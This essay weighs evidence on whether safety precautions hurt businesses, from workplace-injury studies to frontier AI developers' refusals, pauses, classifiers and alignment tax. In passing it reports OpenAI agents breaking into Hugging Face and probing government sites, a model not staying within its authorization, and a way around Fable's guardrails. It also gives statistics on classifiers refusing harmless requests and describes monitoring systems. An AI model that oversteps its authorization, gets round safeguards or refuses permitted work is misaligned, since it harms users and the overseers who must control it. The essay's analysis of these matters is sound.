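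An organisation that discourages its workers from filing injury claims looks safer than it is. Counting only serious injuries reduces this problem, but small employers may still file too few claims. According to Safety+Health's *Safety at small businesses*, small workplaces tend to have higher death rates than larger ones in the same industry, so a clean record at a small firm is weak evidence that it is safe.

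Strong demand may make companies both more likely to have accidents and more likely to survive. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and violations of safety rules at American metal mines rose substantially when world prices for the mines' metals rose, because each hour spent on safety then meant giving up more valuable production. If Oregon's companies behave like the mines, strong demand would increase both injury claims and survival, even at a company that would have done just as well with fewer injuries. Pagell and colleagues controlled for output per worker, which may account for part of this effect but probably not all of it.

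The exposure problem has a standard solution. Solving the demand problem is harder because it requires something, such as the Californian lottery, that changes safety without changing sales.

### Can both results be right?

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, mainly because they examined changes of very different sizes. An inspection reduced injuries by about 9%, whereas the Oregon study compared organisations that had injuries with organisations that had none.

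If the Oregon result is entirely causal, eliminating all injuries would raise an organisation's annual risk of closing by 56%. If the effect is proportional, a 9.4% reduction in injuries would raise that risk by about 5%, which would have increased the share of California firms that closed from 5.6% to 5.9%. The California study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points, so it had almost no chance of detecting one of 0.3. Detecting a difference that small would have required more than 90,000 pairs of firms, and the study had 409.

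The precautions may also have been of different kinds. Inspectors enforce rules that a firm's rivals are supposed to follow too, and a firm that breaks them can often comply cheaply. An employer trying to prevent every serious injury has to pay for the most expensive precautions as well. Complying with the rules could therefore cost almost nothing, even if trying to prevent every serious injury made a company fail sooner.

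Firm size may also matter. The Californian firms had an average of 34 employees. In Oregon, organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and the gain was largest in those with more than 100. The Californian sample may therefore have included few of the companies for which safety was expensive.

Whether rivals bore the same cost matters less. Cal/OSHA inspected individual firms, so an inspected firm had to pay for improvements that its uninspected competitors could put off. Oregon's safer organisations also competed with less safe ones. Neither study examined a new rule that raises every company's costs at once. If an inspected Californian firm had lost customers to the uninspected firm it was matched with, the gap in their sales would have looked bigger, but the researchers found no gap.

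The choice of outcome can't explain the disagreement either, because both studies measured survival. The length of the studies is probably not the main reason, since Pagell and colleagues examined both short-term and long-term survival in Oregon. Length might still contribute, because a small annual cost could take more than a decade to close a company, and the Oregon study ran for 25 years while the Californian one followed firms to 2006 at the latest.

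The Oregon and Californian results don't conflict if the Oregon result comes mostly from demand or from firms shrinking before they close. Modest, enforced safety improvements probably don't do large damage to a small firm, and the Californian evidence deserves more weight on that question. The Oregon study is almost the only large body of evidence on the cost of going much further than the law requires, but it can't separate that cost from the effects of high demand.

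### When money is short

Several other studies test whether a company's finances affect its injury rate. Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to company accounts for 2002–2009. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's debt relative to its assets was followed by about 5.6% more injuries the next year. Injuries were related to past debt but not to future debt, which is some evidence that injuries weren't causing the debt.

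They also used three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. The results implied that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. It's hard to see how poor management, which might cause both cash shortages and accidents, would produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

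Lenders can have a similar effect. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain influence over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries among ordinary employees then become more common.

Financial markets put pressure on healthy companies too. According to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?*, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts had 10% to 15% more injuries than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. They attribute the difference to heavier workloads and to cuts in training and maintenance. The link was weaker in states where injuries raised workers' compensation costs more, so managers seem to cut safety less when injuries cost the company more.

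*The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health* (McManus and Schaur, 2014) studied injury rates at American manufacturers as imports from China grew between 1996 and 2007. Over five years, the average increase in imports raised the growth of injury rates by about 13 percentage points at the smallest tenth of plants and 10 points at the median plant. The effect at the largest plants was not significant.

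McManus and Schaur explain this by arguing that a company pays the later costs of today's injuries only if it survives until they come due. Suppose a precaution costs $70,000 and would prevent injuries that would cost the company $100,000 next year. The expected saving is $95,000 for a company with a 95% chance of surviving the year, which justifies the precaution, but only $50,000 for a company with a 50% chance, which doesn't. Airlines may behave the same way. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and co-authors that linked debt to accidents only at carriers whose debts exceeded their assets.

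If companies in financial trouble cut back on safety, organisations with many injuries should be the most likely to close. Pagell and colleagues found the reverse, so financial distress can't explain the Oregon result and may even have hidden part of it. Demand has the opposite effect on the relationship between injuries and closure, as the mines show. In the same study, Charles and colleagues found that injuries fell when shocks raised a mine's cash flow without making extra production more valuable.

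Cohn and Wardlaw's figures on market value also seem to conflict with the Oregon result. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower value, though they can't rule out other explanations, such as bad management. Both results could still be true, because a company's value reflects the future costs of higher wages, lower productivity and lawsuits, and a company can bear those costs for decades without closing.

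These studies show that managers under pressure treat safety as something they can cut. This suggests that they believe cutting it will help them in the short run, but it doesn't establish that they are right.

### Competition at nuclear plants

Stronger commercial incentives don't seem to have reduced safety in nuclear power. From the late 1990s, almost half of America's 103 reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that deregulation and the accompanying mergers were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, and found that safety did not deteriorate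 after the sales and improved on some measures.

One plausible reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so poor maintenance loses its owner money almost immediately. At the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study, by contrast, skipping maintenance improved the next set of results.

Hausman had to rely on smaller events, such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation, because severe accidents are too rare to study directly. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year. With 103 reactors, there is a 90% chance of no severe accident in ten years. If the new owners doubled the risk, that chance would still be 81%, so a decade without a severe accident is almost no evidence that the risk stayed the same.

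### How far the comparison reaches

Catastrophic harm from AI would have the same problem, and there is no long record of smaller AI accidents known to share its causes. Workplace injuries are frequent enough that companies can learn from them and researchers can detect a 9% change. Even at work, common accidents can be a poor guide to rare ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it measured its progress on safety by how rarely its model gives customers harmful answers.

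Injured workers can also cost their employer money in ways that outsiders can't, by claiming compensation, demanding higher wages for dangerous work or leaving. Employers pay for part of the harm through regular insurance premiums, which often rise with a company's injury record. But they still bear only part of the total cost. Levine roughly estimates that injuries at an average firm in the Californian study cost about $183,000 a year in medical care and lost earnings, of which workers' compensation covered about $25,000, or 14%.

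Strangers harmed by an AI model can do none of this, and a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. In McManus and Schaur's terms, every developer would then resemble a small plant facing closure, even if its finances were sound. So even if workplace safety costs employers almost nothing, precautions against catastrophe might cost developers more.

Safety work can also help in emergencies nobody planned for. Cohn and co-authors found that workplaces with better injury records before the pandemic had fewer COVID-19 infections at work in 2020, even among workplaces of the same company. They also found that companies with worse records had lower share returns early in the pandemic. A developer with good monitoring and well-rehearsed procedures might benefit in the same way during a crisis that interrupted its own business. However, infections disrupted the companies where they occurred, so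 those companies had a direct interest in preventing them.

The workplace studies include no close equivalent to delaying the release of an AI model, so they can't be used to estimate what a developer loses by doing so. A manufacturer that stops a production line for a day to repair it loses a day's output and can often make it up later.

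## What the record of frontier AI developers shows

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The argument that cautious developers lose ground to competitors therefore rested on economic theory and on evidence from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin margins sometimes cut corners on safety.

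The theory concerns products that are expensive to develop and cheap to supply. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query cost a few cents. Suppose two developers sell to a market worth $5 billion a year. Customers split evenly if the models are equally good, but if one is slightly better, 80% choose it. A developer that falls slightly behind loses $1.5 billion a year in sales, but its costs barely fall because it has already paid for the training. Bengio adds that a risky release can damage customers' trust, which might give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests.

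The theory also assumes strong network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Its example is social media, where people go where their friends are. A bank doesn't get better answers from an AI model when other banks use it too, so the winning AI company may take less of the market than the comparison with social media implies.

The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, cites six works for its warning about competitive disadvantage. Three are papers on modelling AI races, one is a review of companies' safety research and incentives, and one is an argument for cooperation between developers. These five analyse incentives and don't measure business that a developer lost. The newer work by Tsoy and by Fernández Domingos and Han doesn't measure lost business either. Tsoy's is a market model, and the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's only played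 the role of developers. The most direct evidence is therefore a few cases.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, the US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

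Anthropic sued. In August, a federal district court largely ruled in its favor, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. By 26 October, when Anthropic published its prospectus, it had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The contract at stake was worth $200 million, or about four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in about $4.8 billion that quarter, or $53 million a day, as estimated from its half-year revenue and its growth in the third quarter. Losing other federal business would add to the loss. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and a share of workflows can't be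 converted into dollars.

Losing a customer to a rival hurts a company's relative position by more than the amount it loses, because the rival also gains business. If the whole $200 million went to one competitor, the gap between the two companies would change by $400 million.

Anthropic's sales still rose steeply. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September, up from more than 950 in the previous twelve. These customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

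These figures don't separate customers who admired the refusal from customers who wanted the model. Another figure in the prospectus suggests that the refusal can't explain most of the growth. Customers who were already buying from Anthropic a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold by September. They had chosen Claude months before the dispute, so it can't have attracted them, though it may have affected how much more they bought.

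The case also combines two costs. Anthropic would have lost the contract even if the government had simply gone to another supplier. The designation and the order to other agencies were additional penalties, which the district court considered unlawful. A developer that refused the same terms under a different government might lose only the contract.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, partly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two months later it released Fable, a version with guardrails. According to *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), the government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, apparently after learning of a way around the guardrails. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every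 customer. It objected that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting.

Anthropic chose only the first two months of the wait. Its second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day. If general access to Mythos would have raised revenue by 5%, waiting sixty days cost about $380 million in sales. At 20%, it cost about $1.5 billion. The percentage is unknown because no similar company released the same model in April.

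The net cost could be much lower if computing power was scarce, and Thompson writes that supply doesn't meet demand. Suppose a developer can earn $100 million a day by running an existing model on its chips, or $104 million by running a new one. Holding back the new model costs $4 million a day, even if customers would have spent $60 million a day on it, because the developer can use those chips to run the existing model. A developer whose chips would otherwise sit idle would lose nearly all of the $60 million.

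The warnings may also have worked as advertising. Thompson sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's statements about its models as scaremongering to market them, although he finds the case for a cautious release believable. If the cynics are right, Anthropic later recovered some of the lost sales. But a company that publicly calls its product dangerous also gives a government a reason to restrict it, and the warnings may have been partly responsible for the June suspension.

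According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's prospectus discloses that the company also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay won't affect sales until the model would have come out, and by then customers will also be responding to rivals' releases.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the government became public, and the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic accepted a cost for the sake of caution in the dispute, whereas dropping the pledge removed a possible future cost. A researcher who compared sales before and after February couldn't separate the effects of the two decisions.

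Dropping the pledge may also have had little immediate effect on sales, because a promise to pause reduces sales only when it forces a pause. Until then, it can affect the business through expectations, for instance if investors fear an interruption or researchers join because they trust the promise.

Skeptics see the decision as proof that costly commitments don't last. They argue that companies make such promises while the dangerous systems are years away, then revise them when keeping them is about to become expensive. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier example. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. By then it had published general capability thresholds for the fourth level, but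 not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised.

Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. That could be a fair defense, since the company wrote the first policy for systems nobody had yet built. But if it were mainly correcting early mistakes, some corrections should make its commitments more expensive, and both of these changes made them cheaper. It did apply the third-level precautions to Opus 4, though, so it kept a part of the policy that affected a product on sale.

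Even on the skeptics' reading, the episode shows only what Anthropic's managers expected to happen if they stopped while competitors continued, not whether they were right. The same is true of companies' decisions to cut workplace safety when money is short.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has interrupted its work for longer and more visibly. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company paused training again in September (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Reuters then relayed a Wall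 Street Journal report that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

OpenAI's sales apparently rose sharply in the same weeks. The Business Times put its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, revenue rose by up to three-quarters in about seven weeks.

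This doesn't show that pausing was free. A developer earns money from models it has already trained, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A pause in training delays the next model, so the cost of the pause would appear months later. The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how much more that model would have earned than its predecessor, and on what rivals sell in the meantime.

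The pauses also followed serious incidents. After such an incident, a developer that carries on may face lawsuits, regulation or another break-in, so pausing may be its cheapest option. That choice differs from the one a developer faces when it considers pausing before anything has gone wrong.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A prospectus has an advantage over an interview or a blog post because investors can sue if it misleads them. But a company is harder to sue for hiding a danger it has warned about, so its lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of in the risk factors, the section on what could go wrong. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance scholar Jay Ritter says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

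Even so, Anthropic's list of risks is long, filling 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length may reflect unusual dangers, careful lawyers or both. A statement that something "could adversely affect our business" doesn't give the likelihood or size of the harm.

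Anthropic presents safety to investors partly as an asset. In their letter, the founders call the company "deeply values-driven" and say they started it in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also warns that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and financial results. If customers pay extra for a reputation for safety, Anthropic has more to lose from an accident than a rival without that reputation. Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1 filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation.

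Safety also appears as a cost, much of it from conflict with the government. Newsbeast reports that Anthropic lists investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions affecting its employees as possible consequences of its public positions. Nolan adds that, according to the prospectus, the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. None of the studies of older industries measured this kind of cost, and safety measures such as machine guards don't usually bring a factory into conflict with the government.

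Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Friedman's complaint that managers spend other people's money has less force here, because investors had notice when they bought their shares that profit wasn't the company's only aim.

The most useful statements describe present conditions, because they commit the company to more than a list of possibilities does. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports several from a draft that Reuters saw before the public filing. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. It described the returns on its safety investment as unclear and did not disclose the amount. It also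 wrote that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. These statements support the view that safety research takes resources from model development and that delaying a release reduces revenue. They don't quantify these losses or any gains that might offset them.

Anthropic has published one figure that allows a rough estimate of what safety costs it. In a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development went to safety. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If half of that went to research and development, and the sample week was typical, safety work used about $270 million of computing power in six months, or 1.6% of revenue. The share spent on research and development is a guess, Anthropic decided what counted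 as safety, and some of that work probably makes Claude a better product. The estimate also leaves out salaries and the cost of delay.

After a close reading of the public filing, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would make sense in a document for prospective investors. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive emphasized both points to a critic from the AI safety world.

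### The race to the top

Nathan Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that he thought fit poorly with its mission. In a reply that appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic has long pursued a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He writes that this is "hugely more effective" if the company doing it is at the frontier.

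According to this argument, developers can avoid the outcome the race model predicts if customers, employees or regulators push rivals to adopt the leader's precautions. The leader is then at a disadvantage only until its rivals adopt them, and the change in the industry is permanent.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Obsolete notes that other leading developers released their own versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. But publishing a framework costs a company much less than pausing development, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its most expensive promise. Governments were also pressing companies for safety plans during those years, so the others might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example.

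Amodei also argues that Anthropic's commercially costly choices over the past year far outweigh Calvin's list. The table lists some of the choices he names and a reason each might have cost less than it seems.

| Choice | What Anthropic may have given up | Why the competitive cost may be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB-53 | Political goodwill | The law also binds other large developers |
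| Strong filters on biology | Customers whose legitimate requests the filters block | Less exposure to lawsuits and bans after misuse |
| Delaying Mythos | Two months of wider sales | The chips could run other models |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract and other federal business | Possible goodwill among customers and staff |
| Not selling to companies based in China | Sales to those companies | Fewer chances for Chinese rivals to copy its models |
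| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Part of the owners' stake | The gift doesn't slow product development |

The last row could easily be the largest. If the gift is 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation some investors were using in late October. But it dilutes the shareholders without taking computing power or time away from Claude, so it could cost the owners a lot of money without changing the company's competitive position.

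Mowshowitz agrees that the choices came at substantial cost, though he believes other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. If so, Anthropic deserves less credit for accepting the cost in those cases, but the cost is still evidence of how caution affects a business. Amodei gives no total, and an outsider can't calculate one.

### A license to compete hard

Thompson argues that because Anthropic believes in its own commitment to safety, it feels free to favor its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. A company that is sure the world is safer with it in the lead will see every step that keeps it there as a safety measure. It can buy more computing power, release a powerful model and fight a government order with a clear conscience. An ordinary company doing the same things for money might hesitate, or struggle to persuade idealistic researchers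 to help.

Several items on Calvin's list fit this description, including computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy internal spending to speed up AI research, the dropped pledge, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answers that the deals and research spending are ordinary business and that the change to the pledge was necessary for flexibility.

Thompson and Amodei both think Anthropic's concern for safety helps explain why it competes so hard, and both could expect the company to do well. Their accounts differ when caution conflicts with leadership. On Amodei's account, Anthropic sometimes accepts a real commercial loss, and his best example is its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. If Thompson's account fully explains Anthropic's conduct, caution should give way whenever it seriously threatens the company's lead, and the best example is the dropped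 pledge. The direct cost of the refusal was about four days of revenue, whereas a pause could have lost the company its place at the frontier. So Anthropic may be willing to accept losses for safety up to a limit, with the refusal falling within that limit and a pause beyond it.

Anthropic's position on slowing down is consistent with such a limit. In September, Amodei called for developers to build ever more powerful models more slowly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A cynical company would take that position because it costs it little, and a sincere one might take it because it believes the race model. An outsider can't tell from this decision alone which kind of company Anthropic is.

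### Why Anthropic's growth settles nothing

Anthropic's commercial success looks like evidence that caution is good for business. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told *Fortune* that this success follows from the company's goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand.

That is plausible for safety work that customers notice, such as making a model do what it is told. But even if Amodei is right about controllable models, the growth would be little evidence about precautions that protect people who aren't customers.

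The timing of the growth doesn't suggest that safety caused it either. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion in July. Growth rates calculated from these figures and the later quarterly revenue are approximate.

| Period | Average growth per month | Events |
|---|---|---|
| March to July 2025 | 34% | Opus 4 released with a weakened commitment |
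| July 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 23% | Pentagon refusal and dropped pledge, near the end |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 34% | Mythos withheld; Fable released, then suspended |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 13–14% | Fable available again; GPT-6 Astra released |

The timing of changes in Anthropic's growth could be used to argue either that caution increases sales or that it reduces them. Growth sped up after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, but it also sped up after the company dropped its pledge, and it slowed after the delay of Mythos. Growth in the spring of 2026 was no faster than it had been a year earlier, before any of these events. Mowshowitz's explanations for the slower third quarter include customers' dislike of several Claude models, problems with data retention in Fable, a strong rival in Astra and a seasonal dip in use.

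Other explanations account for Anthropic's overall growth equally well. Claude is good at programming, which companies already pay people high salaries to do. Anthropic also focused early on selling to businesses. Amodei told Big Technology that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies building its models into their own products. If those companies' sales grew quickly, Anthropic's would too, whatever they thought of its safety policies.

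Investors' valuations are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's rose from about $300 billion in December 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so the dispute with the government didn't deter investors. But some investors then cut their estimates of its value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week of October, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. The effect of one safety decision would be hard to detect among changes that large.

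Anthropic is also a selected case, because its success is the reason people ask whether safety helped it. A careful developer that ran out of money in its second year would attract far less attention, and few people would cite it as evidence that caution fails.

Answering the question would require comparing Anthropic with a company that had the same founders, models and customers but spent less on safety, and no such company exists. OpenAI is a poor substitute because it has different products and has also given up time and a planned release for safety. If refusing the Pentagon's terms had raised or lowered Anthropic's second-quarter revenue by 5%, the change would have been about $580 million, almost three times the value of the contract. Revenue more than doubled that quarter, so outsiders could not have told whether the refusal had added that amount or subtracted it.

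## Experiments inside one AI company and with its customers

An AI developer can test how customers respond to a new safeguard because it controls which accounts receive it and when. If it chooses the accounts at random, those still waiting show what the others would have done without the safeguard. The same test can't be run on a whole company, since there is no copy of Anthropic that spent less on safety.

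These experiments work for one safeguard at a time, so it helps to divide the cost of safety into parts. A safeguard can use extra computing power, make a model refuse harmless requests or perform worse at its tasks, delay a release, or take up the time of staff who would otherwise build products. Developers and academics have published figures for computing, refusals and task performance, but very little on delays and staff time.

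### Computing power

Developers often run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version raised computing costs by 23.7%, while the next adds about 1%. The newer version saves computation by checking in stages. A first check, which needs very little computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that needs more.

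OpenAI uses far more computing power for a different kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The system looks for unauthorized access, data theft and similar behavior by models that can use tools, and it passes doubtful cases to automated investigators that examine the full sequence of events. OpenAI first required this for training and internal tests. It has since added similar monitoring to all the tool-using work that customers do with GPT-6 Astra, and says this comes "with significant compute cost".

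As with the delay to Mythos, the cost depends on whether the developer has chips to spare. If it does, a 20% overhead raises the computing bill by 20% for the work it applies to. If it doesn't, chips that used to do 120 units of customers' work can do only 100, so the developer loses a sixth of the sales those chips supported.

### Harmless requests refused

Anthropic reports that its first classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%, apparently meaning percentage points. Its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

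These averages don't show which users get refused. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. If chemists made up 1% of users and had their questions refused at the higher rate, while nobody else was refused, the average refusal rate would be only 0.26%, but the developer might still lose most of its chemists.

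Claude Fable 5 had much broader filters when it came out in June 2026. Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When a filter triggered in the company's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Developers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal unless they had switched on the same fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the model with and without the fallback.

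| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 answers the refused questions | Refused questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changes, while the science score drops by 38 points. A customer who has the fallback loses much less, only the difference between the two models' answers. Another test, Agents' Last Exam, gives a rough idea of that difference. Fable scored 1.0 point below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the long tasks it handled alone, and 2.0 points below on all the tasks, including those where the fallback to Opus was used. The fallback therefore seems to have lowered Fable's score by about one point relative to GPT-5.5.

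A model may refuse less often because a classifier gets more accurate or because the developer permits more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because Anthropic now allows users to look for software vulnerabilities with the model. The new safeguards therefore restrict less, and the 60% drop can't all be credited to greater accuracy.

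### Worse performance

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated work, which researchers call a safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering:

Δ = *J*(after safety training) − *J*(before safety training)

*J* is the model's reasoning performance. If *J* falls from 70% to 63%, Δ is −7 points and the tax is 7 points. If *J* stays the same or rises, there is no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes there is always a tax.

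How much reasoning accuracy a model loses in safety training depends heavily on the training data. In *Safety Tax* (2025), researchers trained a reasoning model called s1.1-32B on two sets of safety examples. Average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09% with a set called SafeChain and by 30.91% with one called DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal also made the model safer than SafeChain did, so a developer who chose SafeChain to preserve accuracy would get less protection.

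Some of the loss may be avoidable, though. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the hypothesis that safety examples harm reasoning when another model or a person has written them in an unfamiliar style. The researchers rewrote the examples to resemble the target model's own output. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary training on the DirectRefusal dataset, and safety held up.

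These experiments add safety training after the models have learned to reason, and a frontier developer may do it differently. They also don't show what a point of accuracy is worth. Customers might not notice a small drop on a mathematics benchmark but might leave over an equally small drop in coding.

### Delay and staff time

OpenAI writes that tightening the security of its research systems "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. A developer could measure staff time by having engineers log their hours by project.

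Developers can also avoid delaying a release by blocking more questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic later reduced the biology fallbacks by about 85%. An estimate of what these safeguards cost the company would therefore be high if it counted only refusals and low if it counted only days of delay.

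### A randomised rollout

None of these figures shows how customers responded. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. This is one person's account of his own customers, without a count of how many left.

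Comparing customers of Fable 5 with those of Claude Mythos 5 would mix the effect of safeguards with differences between the customers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model at the same price with some safeguards lifted, but Anthropic gave it to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, which would have used it differently from the general public even with the same safeguards.

Assigning start dates by lottery removes that problem. The company lists the eligible accounts, groups them by type and size, and randomly draws a start date for each account within its group. A third might get the safeguard in January, a third in February and the rest in March. During January, the company compares the first third with everyone else on usage, cancelled subscriptions and complaints. It should choose the main outcome before the rollout starts.

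The number of accounts needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of accounts that would leave in the period anyway, and *d* is the change the company wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 and 0.84 are the same figures for 5% significance and 80% power as in the event studies. If 5% of accounts leave in a period and the company wants to detect a change of a quarter of a percentage point, then

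*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0025² ≈ 119,000

| Change in the share leaving | Accounts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point (5% to 6%) | 7,400 |
| 0.5 points | 30,000 |
| 0.25 points | 119,000 |
| 0.1 points | 745,000 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of accounts needed. The formula slightly understates this number because it assumes both groups have the variance of the 5% group. Using the variance at 5.25% for the second group raises the number from 119,000 to about 122,000.

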